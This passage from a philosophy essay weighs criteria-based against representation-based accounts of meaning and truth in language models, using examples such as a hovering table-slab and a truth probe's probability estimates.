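Smolin and Wilder see their work as a complement to research on activations, because researchers can use a precise description of a model's behaviour to work out what to look for inside it. This suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts, in which the shared criteria for "table" determine what counts as using the word correctly, and a model's representations explain how it does so. Goldstein and Levinstein say they are mainly interested in the model's internal states rather than the text it produces, so they and a defender of criteria may often be answering different questions.

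The view fits the cases fairly well. Nadia needs no brain scan, because her use of the word meets the criteria. The model that gives wrong answers about Bob has made mistakes by the public standard, and its internal state explains why the right answer can reappear. Block's machine gives correct answers, but its tape explains them in a way that rules out any understanding on the machine's part.

Defenders of criteria must admit, however, that discoveries about a model's internals can overturn a judgment based on how it uses words. Defenders of representations must admit that a sentence can be about tables, and be true, even though nobody has found an internal state behind it and perhaps none exists. Anyone who thinks a word can be about something only because of an internal state will reject the second point.

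People who accept the view still disagree about unfamiliar cases. Some cases are unfamiliar only to the model, and the two accounts do not conflict over these. If the model has never encountered a flap hinged to a caravan wall, English speakers can still tell it that the flap is a table, and knowledge of its representations may help researchers predict whether it will get this right.

Other cases are unfamiliar to everyone. Imagine a slab that hovers at waist height above a magnet and sinks into the floor whenever the room is empty. Speakers have never had to decide whether it is still a table when it is under the floor. A defender of criteria will say there is no correct answer until they do. A defender of representations may say that the model's state already applies to the slab or doesn't, and that an experiment could probably show which. But as Kripke argued about addition, what a speaker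 is disposed to say does not determine what she ought to say. The state's past usefulness is consistent with its having the function of tracking things people put plates on, which might exclude the sunken slab, or of tracking a kind of furniture, which might include it.

The disagreement over "true" has practical consequences, because a sentence can be true or false even if nobody can yet check it. Suppose a probe that has done well on every sentence people could check gives such a sentence a 0.93 probability of being true. A defender of representations can treat this as evidence, much as people trust a thermometer at temperatures nobody could survive. A defender of criteria will want to know what supports the sentence by the standards of its own subject. The probe gives only a number, whereas a geologist with an opinion on something nobody has measured can give reasons that other geologists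 can examine.
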